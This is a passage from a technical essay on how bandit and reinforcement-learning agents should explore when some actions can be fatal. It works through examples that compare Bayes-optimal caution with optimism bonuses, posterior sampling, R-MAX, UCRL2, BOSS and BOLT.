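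In the standard bandit, therefore, an agent never has reason to avoid an arm merely because it is uncertain. The agent may decline an unfamiliar arm because its prospects are poor, but if an unfamiliar arm and a thoroughly familiar one have the same expected reward per pull, the unfamiliar arm is always at least as good a choice.

### When a pull can end the whole process

The discount factor in the standard bandit can represent a constant chance of dying at each step. But this chance is the same whichever arm the agent pulls, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid one arm rather than another.

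Suppose two independent burrows can each be visited once. A visit to burrow A brings an expected reward of R_A and ends everything with probability Q_A, and R_B and Q_B are the same quantities for burrow B. The agent collects the second reward only if it survives the first visit, so the two orders are worth

A first: R_A + (1 − Q_A)R_B

B first: R_B + (1 − Q_B)R_A.

Subtracting the second from the first leaves Q_B R_A − Q_A R_B. This is positive exactly when R_A/Q_A is greater than R_B/Q_B, so the agent should go first to the burrow with the higher ratio of reward to chance of death.

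For example, suppose burrow A offers 3 meals on average with a 10% chance of death, and burrow B offers 6 meals with a 40% chance. B offers twice as many meals per visit, but its ratio of meals to probability of death is 15, compared with 30 for A. Visiting A first yields an average of 3 + 0.9 × 6 = 8.4 meals, while visiting B first yields 6 + 0.6 × 3 = 7.8. The order changes how much the agent eats on average, but not its 54% chance of surviving both visits.

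When a familiar place is added, the rule for ordering visits also makes the agent avoid some places entirely. Suppose the familiar place pays 1 meal a step with a 5% chance of death. Its ratio is 1/0.05, or 20, however often the agent uses it. The agent should visit burrow A, which has a ratio of 30, then settle in the familiar place and never visit burrow B. Visiting burrow B before settling would yield an average of 6 + 0.6 × 20 = 18 meals, compared with 20 for settling without visiting it.

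Sonin (2007), in *A Generalized Gittins Index for a Markov Chain and its Recursive Calculation*, traces the simplest version of this result to a 1960 paper by Mitten on the best order for a series of tests that ends at the first failure. Tests with a higher ratio of reward to chance of failure should come first.

Pandora's boxes change in the same way if they can explode. Suppose the second box has a 5% chance of destroying the agent and the 10 it already holds, and is 5 percentage points less likely to be empty. Its index falls from 13 to 10.4, so the agent should now open the first box before the second. With a 10% chance of an explosion, the index is about 8.7, and the agent should never open the box while it holds 10. Scully and Terenin's theorem covers such cases because in their general model the whole process ends as soon as any arm reaches a terminal state.

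### Reward per chance of death

Most arms allow more than one visit. Sonin defines a generalised index for them, which is the highest ratio of expected reward to the chance of termination over all stopping rules:

$$\alpha(x)=\sup_{\tau>0}\frac{R^{\tau}(x)}{Q^{\tau}(x)}$$

R^τ is the total reward the agent expects before it stops or dies, and Q^τ is the probability that it dies before it stops. In the exchange argument, each complete run of visits now counts as a single visit. If every step carries the same hazard, this index is the Gittins index divided by that hazard, so both rank the arms identically. When hazards differ, the two rankings can differ. Burrow B is better per unit of time, but burrow A is better per chance of death. Sonin concludes that reward per chance of termination is the "true meaning" of the Gittins index.

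This formula gives the same threshold as before for the lethal room from the previous section. If the agent treats its discount factor as a 5% hazard and leaves the room only when it is empty, the ratio is 6/(0.24 + 0.95p). The ratio falls to 20, the figure for the familiar place, when p reaches 0.063.

Sonin also gives a method for calculating the index when an arm has a finite number of states. It starts with the state that has the highest ratio of immediate reward to chance of termination. That ratio is the state's index, because moving on to other states cannot improve it. The method then removes this state, adds the rewards and risks of passing through it to the remaining states, and repeats. In his example, an arm has three states that give rewards of 3, 2 and 1, each with a 10% chance of termination. Their indices are 30, about 23.9 and about 19.4. The last state's index is higher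 than the 10 it would get from its immediate reward alone because it often leads to the other two.

Nash (1980) provides another extension, for problems where the reward from one arm depends on the states of all of them. Glazebrook (1993), in *Indices for Families of Competing Markov Decision Processes with Influence*, describes Nash's result as showing that index policies are optimal when this dependence is multiplicative. Death can be modelled this way by giving each arm a factor that is 1 until that arm kills the agent and 0 afterwards, then multiplying the reward from whichever arm the agent pulls by the factors of the other arms. Permanent injury can be modelled similarly. If a burrow lames the forager and halves what it can gather anywhere else, the burrow's factor drops to 0.5. Crosbie and Glazebrook (2000), in *Evaluating policies for generalized bandits via a notion of duality*,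 note that the theory is straightforward only when all the indices are positive, which they consider an unnatural restriction in practice.

### Where the theorem fails

An index evaluates each arm on its own, so it doesn't account for anything one arm reveals about another. Suppose a burrow has a 10% chance of being lethal and otherwise pays 2.5 for a single visit. The familiar place is worth 20. Going in and then returning is worth 0.9 × (2.5 + 19), or 19.35, so the agent should stay out of this burrow and of a second, independent one of the same kind.

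Suppose instead that the two burrows are either both lethal or both safe, perhaps because any snake in the area uses both. If the agent survives the first, it can enter the second without risk. The plan of visiting both is worth 0.9 × (2.5 + 0.95 × 2.5 + 0.9025 × 20), or about 20.6, so the agent should go in. Each burrow's index is unchanged, so an agent that followed the index would still stay out. Shared information makes the agent bolder here, but it can also make an agent more cautious. For example, a nearby patch of mud might show snake tracks. The mud contains no food, so its index is zero, but looking at it first may save the agent's life.

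The theorem also requires idle arms to stay unchanged, a condition that Jacko (2009), in *An Optimal Index Policy for the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem with Re-Initializing Bandits*, calls crucial to the proof. This condition fails if a predator can move into a burrow while the forager is elsewhere. *Index policies for discounted bandit problems with availability constraints* proves that no index policy is always optimal when arms are only sometimes available. If moving between arms carries a penalty, Glazebrook and Minty (2009), in *A Generalized Gittins Index*, call the problem "famously intractable". Most real environments have such a penalty, since a forager has to walk from one burrow to the next.

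The theorem still holds when hazards vary from state to state, but not when they change with time. Sonin reconciles his result with an older one by Berry and Fristedt, who showed that the theorem needs a discount rate that stays constant over time. A burrow can be more dangerous than a meadow, but if every place becomes more dangerous after dusk, the best order of visits depends on how long each one takes as well as on the indices. A fixed number of steps causes a similar problem, and *Computing a Classic Index for Finite-Horizon Bandits* treats the index rule in that case as a useful but suboptimal heuristic.

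### One-off danger and recurring danger

Reward per chance of death depends on what happens after the first step, and two equally dangerous first steps can lead to very different futures. In this example, two rooms each give a reward of 1.5 on every step the agent survives, and both carry a 10% chance of dying on the first step. The familiar place is again worth 20, and γ is 0.95.

The first room either kills the agent immediately or is safe forever. The agent survives with probability 0.9 and then collects 1.5 a step forever, which is worth 30, so moving in is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27. The second room has a 10% chance of killing the agent on each step, however long it has been there. Moving in permanently is worth 1.35/(1 − 0.855), or about 9.3, where 1.35 is the expected reward per step and 0.855 is the chance of surviving a step multiplied by the discount factor. Entering the second room for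 one step and then leaving is worth 18.45, which is still less than the 20 from staying out.

The agent should therefore enter the first room and stay out of the second. A single step carries the same reward and risk in both, but surviving it shows that the first room is safe, while the second room's risk recurs at every step. For a reward of 1.5 per step, the agent would accept a one-off risk of up to 33%, but a recurring risk of only about 2.4%.

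An agent can thus have good reason to be bolder when it doesn't know whether an option is dangerous than when it knows the risk. The 10% in the first room comes from the agent's ignorance, which one step removes, while the 10% in the second comes from randomness in the world, which the agent fully understands but cannot change.

### Learning about a hazard by surviving it

Most real dangers lie between these two. A forager may not know how often a snake is in a burrow, and each safe visit is weak evidence that snakes are rarely there. A Beta distribution is a standard way to represent such a belief about an unknown probability. Its two parameters work like the tallies described earlier. A Beta(1,9) belief about a hazard is equivalent to starting with a tally of one death and nine survivals, so the expected hazard on the first step is 1/10.

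Every step the agent survives adds one to the second number. The chance of surviving the first step is 9/10, the chance of surviving the second after the first is 10/11, then 11/12, and so on. When these fractions are multiplied, each numerator after the first cancels the previous denominator, and the chance of surviving n steps is

$$\frac{9}{10}\times\frac{10}{11}\times\cdots\times\frac{8+n}{9+n}=\frac{9}{9+n}.$$

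The agent's chance of surviving 20 steps is 9/29, or 31%, compared with 12% under a fixed 10% hazard. The chance is higher because some of the burrows it might be in are much safer than average, and it is likely to survive in those, not because it has become better at avoiding snakes.

The next table compares the three kinds of danger in a room that gives a reward for every step the agent survives. The last column shows the reward per step at which entering the room becomes as good as staying in the familiar place.

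| Danger | Survives 1 step | Survives 20 steps | Value of moving in at 1.5 a step | Reward needed to justify entering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal at once or safe for good | 90% | 90% | 27 | 1.11 |
| Unknown hazard, Beta(1,9) | 90% | 31% | 13.0 | 2.31 |
| Known hazard of 10% a step | 90% | 12% | 9.3 | 3.22 |

At a reward of 1.5 per step, the agent stays out of the room with the unknown hazard, though it would enter for a smaller reward than if it knew the hazard was 10%. If it had ended up inside anyway, perhaps because it was chased there, and had survived 21 steps, it should stay. The expected hazard would by then be about 3.2% and falling, and staying for good would be worth slightly more than 20. Two agents with the same prior and the same rewards can therefore both act optimally when one avoids the room and the other, having already survived in it, stays.

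The rows fall in this order because spreading out a belief about a hazard while keeping its average fixed never lowers the chance of surviving a given number of steps. For instance, a hazard that is equally likely to be zero or 20% per step gives an 82% chance of surviving two steps, against 81% for a known hazard of 10%. As long as no reward is negative, a room with an unknown hazard is worth at least as much as one with a known hazard equal to that average.

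Lethal arms thus make the agent cautious about expected danger, but not about uncertainty itself. In practice, the more uncertain options often also have higher expected danger. Suppose an agent began with a Beta(1,9) belief about the hazard in every room and has since survived 90 steps in one of them. The expected hazard there has fallen to 1%, while in every unvisited room it is still 10%. The agent will look as though it dislikes novelty because it avoids the unvisited rooms for their higher expected hazard.

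### Why death teaches the agent nothing it can use

In the grub example, a failed dig was useful because it gave the forager a reason to leave. Death is also evidence but, as in the lethal room, the agent has no later choice that this evidence could improve. In a lethal environment, an agent can therefore use its own experience of danger only when that experience is favorable, meaning that it survived.

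This is why the expected hazard falls for every agent that is still alive, as it did for AIXI. If hazards vary as the prior assumes, the average hazard among agents that survive ten steps is 5%, which is what those agents believe. The belief misleads them only if the prior is wrong, for example if every room has a hazard of 10%.

Bad news is useful to the agent only if it comes before the agent enters the burrow. The agent might see tracks, smell a predator or watch another animal die inside. Such warnings restore the agent's ability to drop a bad arm, which is what makes ordinary bandits so favourable to exploration.

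### What a warning is worth

The room is either lethal at once or safe for good, and p is the chance that it is lethal. Entering without knowing which is worth 30(1 − p), and staying away is worth 20. If a sign at the door shows for certain which kind of room it is, the agent enters when the room is safe and stays away otherwise, which is worth 30(1 − p) + 20p.

If the agent would have entered without the sign, the sign is worth 20p, the chance that it saves the agent's life times the value of that life. If the agent would have stayed away, the sign is worth 10(1 − p), because it lets the agent enter a safe room it would otherwise have avoided. The sign is worth 2 when p is 10% and 6 when p is 40%. It is worth most, about 6.7, when p is 1/3, where an agent without a sign would be indifferent about entering.

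An agent may have to spend time to get this information. At p = 10% it should give up one step's food to examine the door, because doing so is worth 0.95 × 29 = 27.55 and entering blind is worth 27. It should not give up two steps' food. At p = 40%, examining the door for one step without food raises its expected return from 20 to 24.7. These pauses are caution in the sense used here, and the agent makes them only because they increase its expected return.

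Weaker signs are worth less. At p = 10%, checking for the shed snakeskin from the earlier example is worth only about 0.55. The agent should glance at the ground if it gives up almost no reward by doing so, but should not spend a step on it. At p = 40%, the same check is worth 1.7, enough to justify a step that earns no reward.

Inspection doesn't help an agent that already understands a danger, unless it reveals when the harm will occur. If the agent knows a room has a fixed 10% hazard, a mark on the door can't reveal anything more about the type of room, but a noise just before an attack would still help.

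Scully and Terenin show how to calculate an index when inspection has two stages, where the agent pays to see a label on a box and then pays again to open it. The calculation works backwards from the value of each possible label to the value of looking at the label. Their theorem applies when the agent must see a box's label before opening it. If the agent can open a box without seeing its label, it must also decide whether to look first, and the index policy is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. A forager that can either study a burrow or walk straight in has this choice at every entrance, so with several burrows it generally has to plan over all of them together.

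## What optimism bonuses and posterior sampling keep and lose

Planning over many unfamiliar places at once usually takes too much computation, so most exploration algorithms use a shortcut. In one, called optimism, the agent treats whatever it has seldom tried as better than its evidence suggests, and keeps trying it until it has enough evidence to judge it. In another, called posterior sampling, the agent draws one possible world at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that world were real.

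Optimism bonuses and posterior sampling both make an agent explore, and several versions have proofs that the agent does almost as well as possible on all but a limited number of steps. But a Bayes-optimal agent also declines to explore when it has too much to lose, and these shortcuts may not preserve that caution.

In the lethal room test case, with a discount factor of 0.95, staying in the familiar place is worth 20. A Bayes-optimal agent enters the room only if p, the chance that it is lethal, is below 0.063.

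### A bonus on the average model

If an agent averages over the possible worlds and plans as if its beliefs will never change, it values entering the room at 19.3 − 19p. The true value is 21.2 − 19p. The difference of 1.9 comes entirely from the option to stay if the room is rich, which is worth 9.5 and arises with probability 0.2. The difference doesn't depend on p, because the agent can't use anything it learns by dying.

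Adding a bonus of exactly 1.9 for a first visit therefore corrects the average model and leaves the caution intact. Other bonuses move the threshold:

| Bonus for a first visit | Enters the room if |
|---|---|
| 0 | never |
| 1 | p is below 0.016 |
| 1.9 | p is below 0.063 |
| 5 | p is below 0.23 |
| 10 | p is below 0.49 |
| 16 | always |

The last row is "always" because p can't exceed 0.8 when the room has a 0.2 chance of being rich. An agent refuses rooms it should enter if its bonus is too small, and enters rooms it should avoid if the bonus is too large. At p = 0.2, for example, an agent with a bonus of 5 enters, although entering is worth only 17.4.

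Many algorithms keep their beliefs fixed while planning, so they count the bonus again on every later visit. This inflates the value of the room but doesn't change the threshold. If one visit with a bonus isn't worth the risk when a safe life follows it, a series of such visits isn't worth it either.

The harder problem is that the right bonus differs from room to room. If the rich room gave a reward of 3 per step instead of 1.5, the option of staying would add 7.6 to the value of entering, and the agent should accept a risk of up to 38%. With a bonus of 1.9, its limit would be below 8%. To set the bonus correctly, a designer has to know the value of the information, which the shortcut was meant to avoid calculating.

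### The size of a bonus that comes with a proof

Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, propose a bonus that depends only on how often the agent has tried an action. Their algorithm, the Bayesian Exploration Bonus, plans over the next H steps with the equation

$$\tilde V_H(s,b)=\max_a\Big\{R(s,a)+\frac{\beta}{1+\alpha_0(s,a)}+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,b,a)\,\tilde V_{H-1}(s',b)\Big\}$$

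Here α₀ is the agent's total count for an action in a given state, including the starting count, and β sets the size of the bonus. The belief b is the same on both sides of the equation, so ordinary methods can solve it.

Kolter and Ng prove that with β = 2H² and rewards between 0 and 1, the agent never values its situation below the Bayes-optimal value. They also prove that, with high probability, its policy is within ε of the Bayes-optimal one on all but a limited number of steps. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, that number grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs times H⁶/ε², and H⁶ is 64 million for a horizon of 20 steps.

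The constant is large because it has to cover every problem. One more observation of an action shifts its predicted probabilities by at most 2/(1 + α₀) in total. An agent can make up to H observations within its horizon, and a shift in probability can affect up to H of future reward, so multiplying all three gives a bonus of 2H²/(1 + α₀).

This bonus is far too large for the lethal room. A discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about 20 steps, so β is 800. If we divide the room's rewards by 1.5 to fit them between 0 and 1, the correct bonus is about 1.27. The formula gives a bonus that small only if the agent starts with a tally equal to about 630 visits. The proof still works if the bonus is capped at H, but that cap is 20, the most the agent could earn over its whole horizon. An agent with that bonus enters the room at every possible p.

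Araya-López, Thomas and Buffet (2012), in *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions (Extended Version)*, report errors in Kolter and Ng's proof. They discussed the errors with Kolter and Ng and describe them as fixable. They also extend the result to discounted rewards, where β must be at least 2H(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95 and a planner that looks H = 150 steps ahead, the minimum β is about 6,000.

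The agent can also die without violating the guarantee, which compares its policy on each step with the best policy from its current state. Entering a lethal room counts as one poor step. After that, every policy earns nothing, so the dead agent matches the Bayes-optimal one forever. Counting poor steps in this way avoids assumptions about whether an agent can get from one state to another, as Kolter and Ng point out, but it also treats a fatal mistake like any other.

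In practice, people use smaller bonuses than the proof requires. Kolter and Ng tested their algorithm on a standard problem with a chain of five states. Moving forward gives no reward until the last state, which gives 1 per step, and going back to the start gives 0.2. Each action has a 20% chance of having the other's effect. With a horizon of 6, the proof requires a β of 72, but the best value they found was 2.5.

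Araya-López and colleagues found a similar pattern on the same chain, with a discount factor of 0.95. When the agent knew nothing about how states were related, it collected a total reward of 343 over 1,000 steps with β at 1, 230 with no bonus, and 165 with β at 150. Nothing in the chain can kill the agent, so the lower reward with β at 150 comes entirely from exploring too much.

### Measuring uncertainty by variance

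A tally doesn't distinguish between ignorance that matters and ignorance that doesn't, and it can't use a clue in one place to learn about another. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, base their bonus on the agent's whole posterior:

$$\beta_R\,\sigma_R(s,a)+\beta_P\sqrt{\sum_{s'}\sigma_P^2(s'\mid s,a)}$$

σ_R is the standard deviation, across the worlds the agent thinks possible, of the expected reward for an action. σ_P is the standard deviation of the probability of moving to state s′. Both measure ignorance and not chance, so a room with a known 10% hazard gets no bonus for its danger. A room that is lethal at once with probability 10% and otherwise safe for good does get one. This is the right distinction to draw, since only the second room has anything to teach.

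But the formula can also increase the exploration bonus when the agent is uncertain about death. In the lethal room, σ_R is 0.6 for every p, so with β_R at about 3.17 and β_P at zero, the bonus is the correct 1.9. If β_P is also 3.17, uncertainty about death adds to the bonus, and the agent enters at any p below about 0.15. At p = 0.1, the danger term in the plan is still −1.9, but the added bonus offsets 1.3 of it.

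Sorg and colleagues prove that if the constants are large enough, the agent will, with high probability, act almost optimally for the true world on all but a limited number of steps. The required constants are again very large. For three states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a failure parameter of 5% in the proof, β_R is about 38 and β_P about 2,160.

They then tested much smaller constants in Hunt the Wumpus, a game where exploring can be fatal. The agent walks through a cave of sixteen squares. One square holds a monster, the wumpus, and each square has a 20% chance of containing a pit. Entering the wumpus's square or a pit ends the game. The agent smells the wumpus when it is in a neighboring square and feels a breeze when a pit is, but it can't tell the direction of either. It has one arrow. The reward is 1 for killing the wumpus, 0 for missing or dying, and −0.01 for every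 other step.

Each game used a new cave, so an agent could not learn from a death. All the agents had the correct prior and updated it properly, so differences in the results came from how they planned. Sorg and colleagues tuned each method's parameter and averaged the results over 500 games:

| Planning method | Average reward per game |
|---|---|
| Average model with variance bonus | 0.508 |
| Average model with bonus shrinking as 1/n | 0.293 |
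| Average model with bonus shrinking as 1/√n | 0.291 |
| Average model with no bonus | 0.266 |
| Best of 20 sampled worlds (BOSS) | 0.183 |

In the table, n is the number of times the agent has tried an action. The tuned variance bonus used a β_P of 0.24. The agent with this bonus took risks where they helped it locate the wumpus, though it sometimes kept looking for pits after it had found its target. The experiment is good evidence that an agent with a bonus can still be usefully cautious if its beliefs include the danger and someone tunes the bonus. It doesn't show how to choose the size of the bonus for an agent that has only one life and no practice games.

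An oversized bonus can also make an agent too cautious. With large 1/√n bonuses, the agents in the cave spent most of their time on safe actions that revealed nothing, such as turning in circles. They expected a bonus for each turn and would have received no more bonuses if they died.

The same thing happens in the room problem if the familiar place has a bonus. Suppose the first-visit bonus is 1.9 and the agent also expects an extra 0.1 on every step in the familiar place. It then values staying at 22, and the highest risk it accepts falls from 6.3% to 5.3%. The 0.1 bonus acts as a danger term because it raises the imagined value of staying alive.

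### Novelty bonuses with no lethal case

Some bonus methods have no prior over dangers. Strehl and Littman's MBIE-EB, which Kolter and Ng compare with their own later algorithm, adds β/√n to the reward for an action and estimates the transition probabilities from the agent's observations. An agent that relies only on its own observations has never recorded its own death, so it estimates a zero chance of dying from anything it has tried.

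The agent's estimate for an unvisited room depends on the designer's default. Suppose the default allows the room to be rich or empty, but not lethal. A first visit is then worth 19.3 plus the bonus, and the agent enters if the bonus is more than 0.7, whatever the actual value of p. With a bonus of 1.9, this agent enters a room that has an 80% chance of killing it, while an agent with the same bonus and the correct prior stays out of any room with a risk above 6.3%.

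The planner lacks caution here because its prior includes no danger, not because of the bonus. Even an exact Bayes-adaptive planner with the same beliefs would go in.

### Optimism about how the world works

An agent can also plan as if the world were better than it expects, instead of adding reward. The simplest version is R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), which assumes that every action it doesn't yet know pays the highest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state that pays the same reward forever. Once it has tried an action enough times, it replaces this assumption with the frequencies it has observed.

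When the highest reward is 1.5, R-MAX values the unvisited room at 30 and the familiar place at 20, so it enters the room whatever p is. Its favourable model does not include the lethal case, so evidence such as a snakeskin at the door would not change the decision.

Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that R-MAX gets close to the best achievable average reward within a number of steps that is polynomial in the size of the problem, the time a good policy needs to get close to its long-run average reward, and the required accuracy. They define the value of a policy by its worst starting state. If one state is a permanent death with zero reward, every policy therefore has value zero, and the guarantee is empty.

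They discuss a related case in which any wrong first move leads to a state of very low value, and no learner without prior knowledge can be expected to make the right one. They consider their results interesting mainly where an agent can reach every state from every other. This is a fair defence for an agent with no prior knowledge, but the agent at the door of the lethal room has some.

R-MAX also needs many tries before it uses its observations. For two states, a horizon of 20 steps, a maximum reward of 1 and an error of 0.1, the formula in the paper gives about four billion tries per action.

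UCRL2, an algorithm from Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, uses its data more gradually. It keeps every world whose rewards and transition probabilities are statistically plausible given the observations so far, then follows the best policy for the most favourable of them. The allowed error in the transition probabilities for an action is

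$$\sqrt{\frac{14\,S\log(2At/\delta)}{\max\{1,N\}}}$$

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, t the current step, δ the accepted chance of failure and N the number of times the agent has tried the action. The error is the sum of the differences between the true and estimated probabilities, ignoring signs, so it can never exceed 2.

Before the first visit to the room, the formula allows an error well above 2, so every possible room is plausible, and UCRL2 picks the best one. Now consider the thousandth step, with three states, two actions and a 5% chance of failure. Even if someone gave the agent a record of 100 earlier visits to the room, all fatal, the allowed error would be about 2.2, and a room that is never fatal would still be plausible.

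*A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Li and colleagues, 2009) introduces BOSS (Best of Sampled Set), which does use a prior. The agent draws K possible worlds from its posterior and merges them into one, where it can choose at every state which world's rules apply. It draws new worlds whenever it has tried some action a set number of times.

In the lethal room, BOSS enters if at least one of its K draws contains a rich room. This happens 67% of the time with five draws and 99% with twenty. These figures are the same for every p, because the agent never acts on a lethal draw. BOSS did badly in the wumpus's cave for a similar reason. On its first step, it turned and fired its only arrow because one of its sampled worlds had the wumpus in the line of fire.

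Asmuth and colleagues prove that BOSS is near-optimal for the true world on all but a limited number of steps, provided that the prior is accurate and K, the number of sampled worlds, is large enough. K must be large so that at least one sampled world is as good as the real one. Raising K therefore strengthens the guarantee but makes BOSS less cautious.

Araya-López and colleagues take a milder approach with BOLT (Bayesian Optimistic Local Transitions). For each action, the planner picks the most favorable next state and adds η imaginary observations of reaching it to the real counts. These additions make bad outcomes less probable in the planner's model but don't rule them out.

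The unknown hazard from the bandit examples shows the effect. The agent starts with a tally of one death and nine survivals, and a Bayes-optimal agent moves into the room if it pays at least 2.31 for each step survived. BOLT adds η survivals to the tally:

| Imaginary survivals (η) | Hazard BOLT plans with | Reward per step needed to enter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3.22 |
| 7 | 5.9% | 2.25 |
| 20 | 3.3% | 1.69 |
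| 150 | 0.6% | 1.13 |

With no imaginary survivals, the agent is too cautious because it ignores the value of what it would learn by surviving. Adding seven makes up for this almost exactly. With 150, the agent treats a dangerous room as nearly safe.

BOLT's proof requires η to equal the planning horizon H, which was about 150 in the chain experiments. With that setting, Araya-López and colleagues show that BOLT stays close to the Bayes-optimal policy on all but a number of steps proportional to H². Their bound for Kolter and Ng's bonus is proportional to H⁴. BOLT was also less sensitive than that bonus to a badly chosen parameter. On the chain, raising η from 7 to 150 reduced BOLT's reward only from about 290 to 279.

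### Posterior sampling at the door

A posterior-sampling agent that draws a new world on every step has a 0.2 chance per step of drawing one with a rich room. It goes in if it draws a rich room, and stays where it is for another step if it draws an empty or lethal one. It learns nothing about the room by staying, so the odds never change, and it has an 89% chance of entering within ten steps.

At p = 0.1, entering is worth 19.3. If W is the value of this way of acting, then

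W = 0.2 × 19.3 + 0.8 × (1 + 0.95W),

which gives W ≈ 19.4. A Bayes-optimal agent stays out and gets 20. The sampling agent enters sooner or later, and it dies in the room with probability 0.1, exactly as if it had walked straight in. It does slightly better than an agent that enters immediately only because it delays a bad decision.

The loss from posterior sampling grows with the danger. At p = 0.5, posterior sampling is worth about 13.1, while staying out is still worth 20. If the room is harmless, posterior sampling is worth 21.0, close to the optimal 21.2. When exploration is dangerous, the agent draws lethal worlds in proportion to their posterior probability, but a lethal draw keeps it out of the room only until the next draw.

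Guez, Silver and Dayan (2014), in *Better Optimism By Bayes*, construct a simpler decision that shows the same failure. One action always pays 0. The other pays 1 in a good world and a negative amount c in a bad world, which has probability p. A Bayes-optimal agent never averages less than 0, since it can always take the first action. A sampling agent takes the second action whenever it draws the good world, so its expected reward is

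(1 − p)(pc + 1 − p).

With p at 0.5 and c at −20, this is −4.75. BOSS does worse because it takes the risky action unless all K draws are bad. With five draws, it averages about −9.2. As c becomes more negative, both methods become arbitrarily worse than never exploring.

A single mistake of this kind might not matter over a long lifetime. But Guez and colleagues also link many such decisions in a loop, each with its own independent reward. The agent can't use what it learns from one decision to predict the next, so it has to try each bad action and take the loss before it can start to avoid that action. With enough decisions in the loop and a discounted objective, the agent never recovers these losses.

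The other examples involve no danger. In one, a reward lies at one end of a corridor, and the agent starts in the middle without knowing which end. An agent that draws a new world on every step keeps changing direction. If each end is ten steps away, it needs 100 steps on average to reach either end, compared with ten for an agent that picks a direction and keeps to it. Drawing less often solves this problem, but the agent can then search the ends in the wrong order. If it starts one step from one end, it should look there first, but half of the time it samples a world with the reward at the far end and goes there instead.

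Guez and colleagues also tested posterior sampling on real data about 8,124 mushrooms. At each step, the agent sees 22 features of a mushroom, such as its colour and smell, and either eats it or ignores it. The reward is 5 for eating an edible mushroom, −15 for eating a poisonous one, and 0 for ignoring either. About 52% are edible, so eating a random mushroom gives an average reward of about −4.6.

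Guez and colleagues compared posterior sampling with a tree-search planner that approximates the Bayes-optimal policy, giving both the same statistical model. The planner earned a positive return even when it started with no labelled mushrooms. Posterior sampling did worse, and although it improved greatly when given five or fifteen labelled mushrooms to start from, its results remained below the planner's. Guez and colleagues suspected that posterior sampling was too optimistic and investigated this with artificial tasks.

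In those tasks, the agent can skip each problem or try up to three options, whose payoffs are 5, 2, 0, −1 or −10 with equal probability. An untried option loses 0.8 on average, so if the problems have nothing in common, the agent should skip them all. A posterior-sampling agent instead samples a possible payoff for each option, and about 78% of the time at least one sample is positive, so it tries an option.

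The tree-search planner skipped more problems when they were less alike and when it didn't know how alike they were. When learning could not prevent losses, it kept its return near zero. Posterior sampling explored too much in every condition. None of these losses is fatal, so caution can matter even when an agent survives all its mistakes.

### When optimism is a good bargain

Optimism works best where the agent can undo its mistakes. For UCRL2, Jaksch and colleagues measure this with the diameter D, the longest average time it takes to get from any state to any other by the quickest route. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's total shortfall from an optimal policy after T steps is at most

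$$34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\log(T/\delta)}$$

The shortfall grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step tends to zero. The agent needs only the number of states and actions and a range for the rewards, not a prior. But recovering from a wrong turn can take up to D steps on average, and if one state is permanent death, D is infinite and the bound is useless. Jaksch and colleagues remark that a finite D "seems necessary" for interesting bounds of this type. They also show that for any algorithm there are problems in which the shortfall is at least proportional to the square root of D.

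The harm from entering the bad room depends on whether the agent can recover, and greater patience reduces the harm of a recoverable mistake but increases that of a fatal one. Suppose the bad room only knocks the agent out for ten steps before it wakes in the familiar place, and p is 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.95, entering is worth about 17.7 and staying is worth 20, so an optimist that enters loses about 2.3. With a discount factor of 0.99, entering is worth about 105 and staying 100, so the Bayes-optimal agent enters too. If the bad room is lethal, entering is worth only about 60 to this more patient agent, compared with 100 for staying.

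These methods also need little computation. A bonus leaves the agent with an ordinary MDP to solve, and BOSS solves at most one merged problem for each pair of state and action. On the five-state chain, where no mistake is permanent, Sorg and colleagues found that an agent with a tuned 1/n, 1/√n or variance bonus collected between 3,430 and 3,465 over 1,000 steps when it had no information about how the states were related. The optimal policy collects 3,677, and an agent that used the average model without a bonus collected 3,078. (These totals use rewards ten times the 1 and 0.2 given above.) An exact Bayes-adaptive plan would gain little more in a setting like this.

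Optimistic algorithms can also provide a guarantee that Bayes-optimal agents lack. An algorithm is PAC-MDP (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") if, in every possible world, it is very likely to act almost as well as an agent that knows that world, on all but a polynomial number of steps. Kolter and Ng prove that an algorithm cannot be PAC-MDP if its bonus shrinks faster than 1/√n, as their own algorithm's does. They also say that the Bayes-optimal policy is not PAC-MDP.

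A choice between two arms shows why. One gives a reward of 0.7 on every pull. The other gives 1 with an unknown probability, which is in fact 0.75, and 0 otherwise. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 that considers all values of this probability equally likely should try the unknown arm first. If the first pull fails, its estimate of the probability falls to 1/3. Even if one more pull would reveal the exact probability, the expected discounted reward from that pull onward would be only about 13.8, compared with 14 from the known arm. The agent therefore switches to the known arm and never learns that the unknown arm is better. This happens at least a quarter of the time.

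An agent with a large enough 1/√n bonus would keep pulling until bad luck could no longer plausibly explain its results. After 100 pulls, its bonus is still a tenth of β, whereas a 1/n bonus has shrunk to a hundredth. The Bayes-optimal agent has made no error by its own standard, because most arms that fail on the first pull really are worse than 0.7, and checking them all would lose more reward than it gained. But someone who wants the agent to find the best arm in every world, and can spare the extra pulls, has good reason to prefer the agent with the 1/√n bonus.

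*Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) observes that PAC-MDP algorithms often explore too much and earn little reward for a long time. As a result, papers that propose these algorithms have seldom included experiments, or have tuned the parameters until their theoretical guarantee no longer applied. Algorithms with tuned bonuses therefore explore less recklessly than the versions the guarantee covers.

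PAC-MDP algorithms need to explore persistently, which is itself dangerous when an action can be fatal. Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers the extreme case, agents that never stop exploring. Liaw and Plaut's abstaining algorithm, designed for irreversible losses, treats the unfamiliar as dangerous rather than promising.

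## Planners that approximate the Bayes-optimal policy

Some methods plan over future beliefs, which optimism bonuses and posterior sampling avoid doing. They examine only a sample of the possible futures, or they learn how to behave by practising in many different worlds. These methods aim to approximate the Bayes-optimal policy, so they should share its caution. How much they share depends on the approximation, which can easily miss rare or delayed dangers.

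### How BAMCP searches

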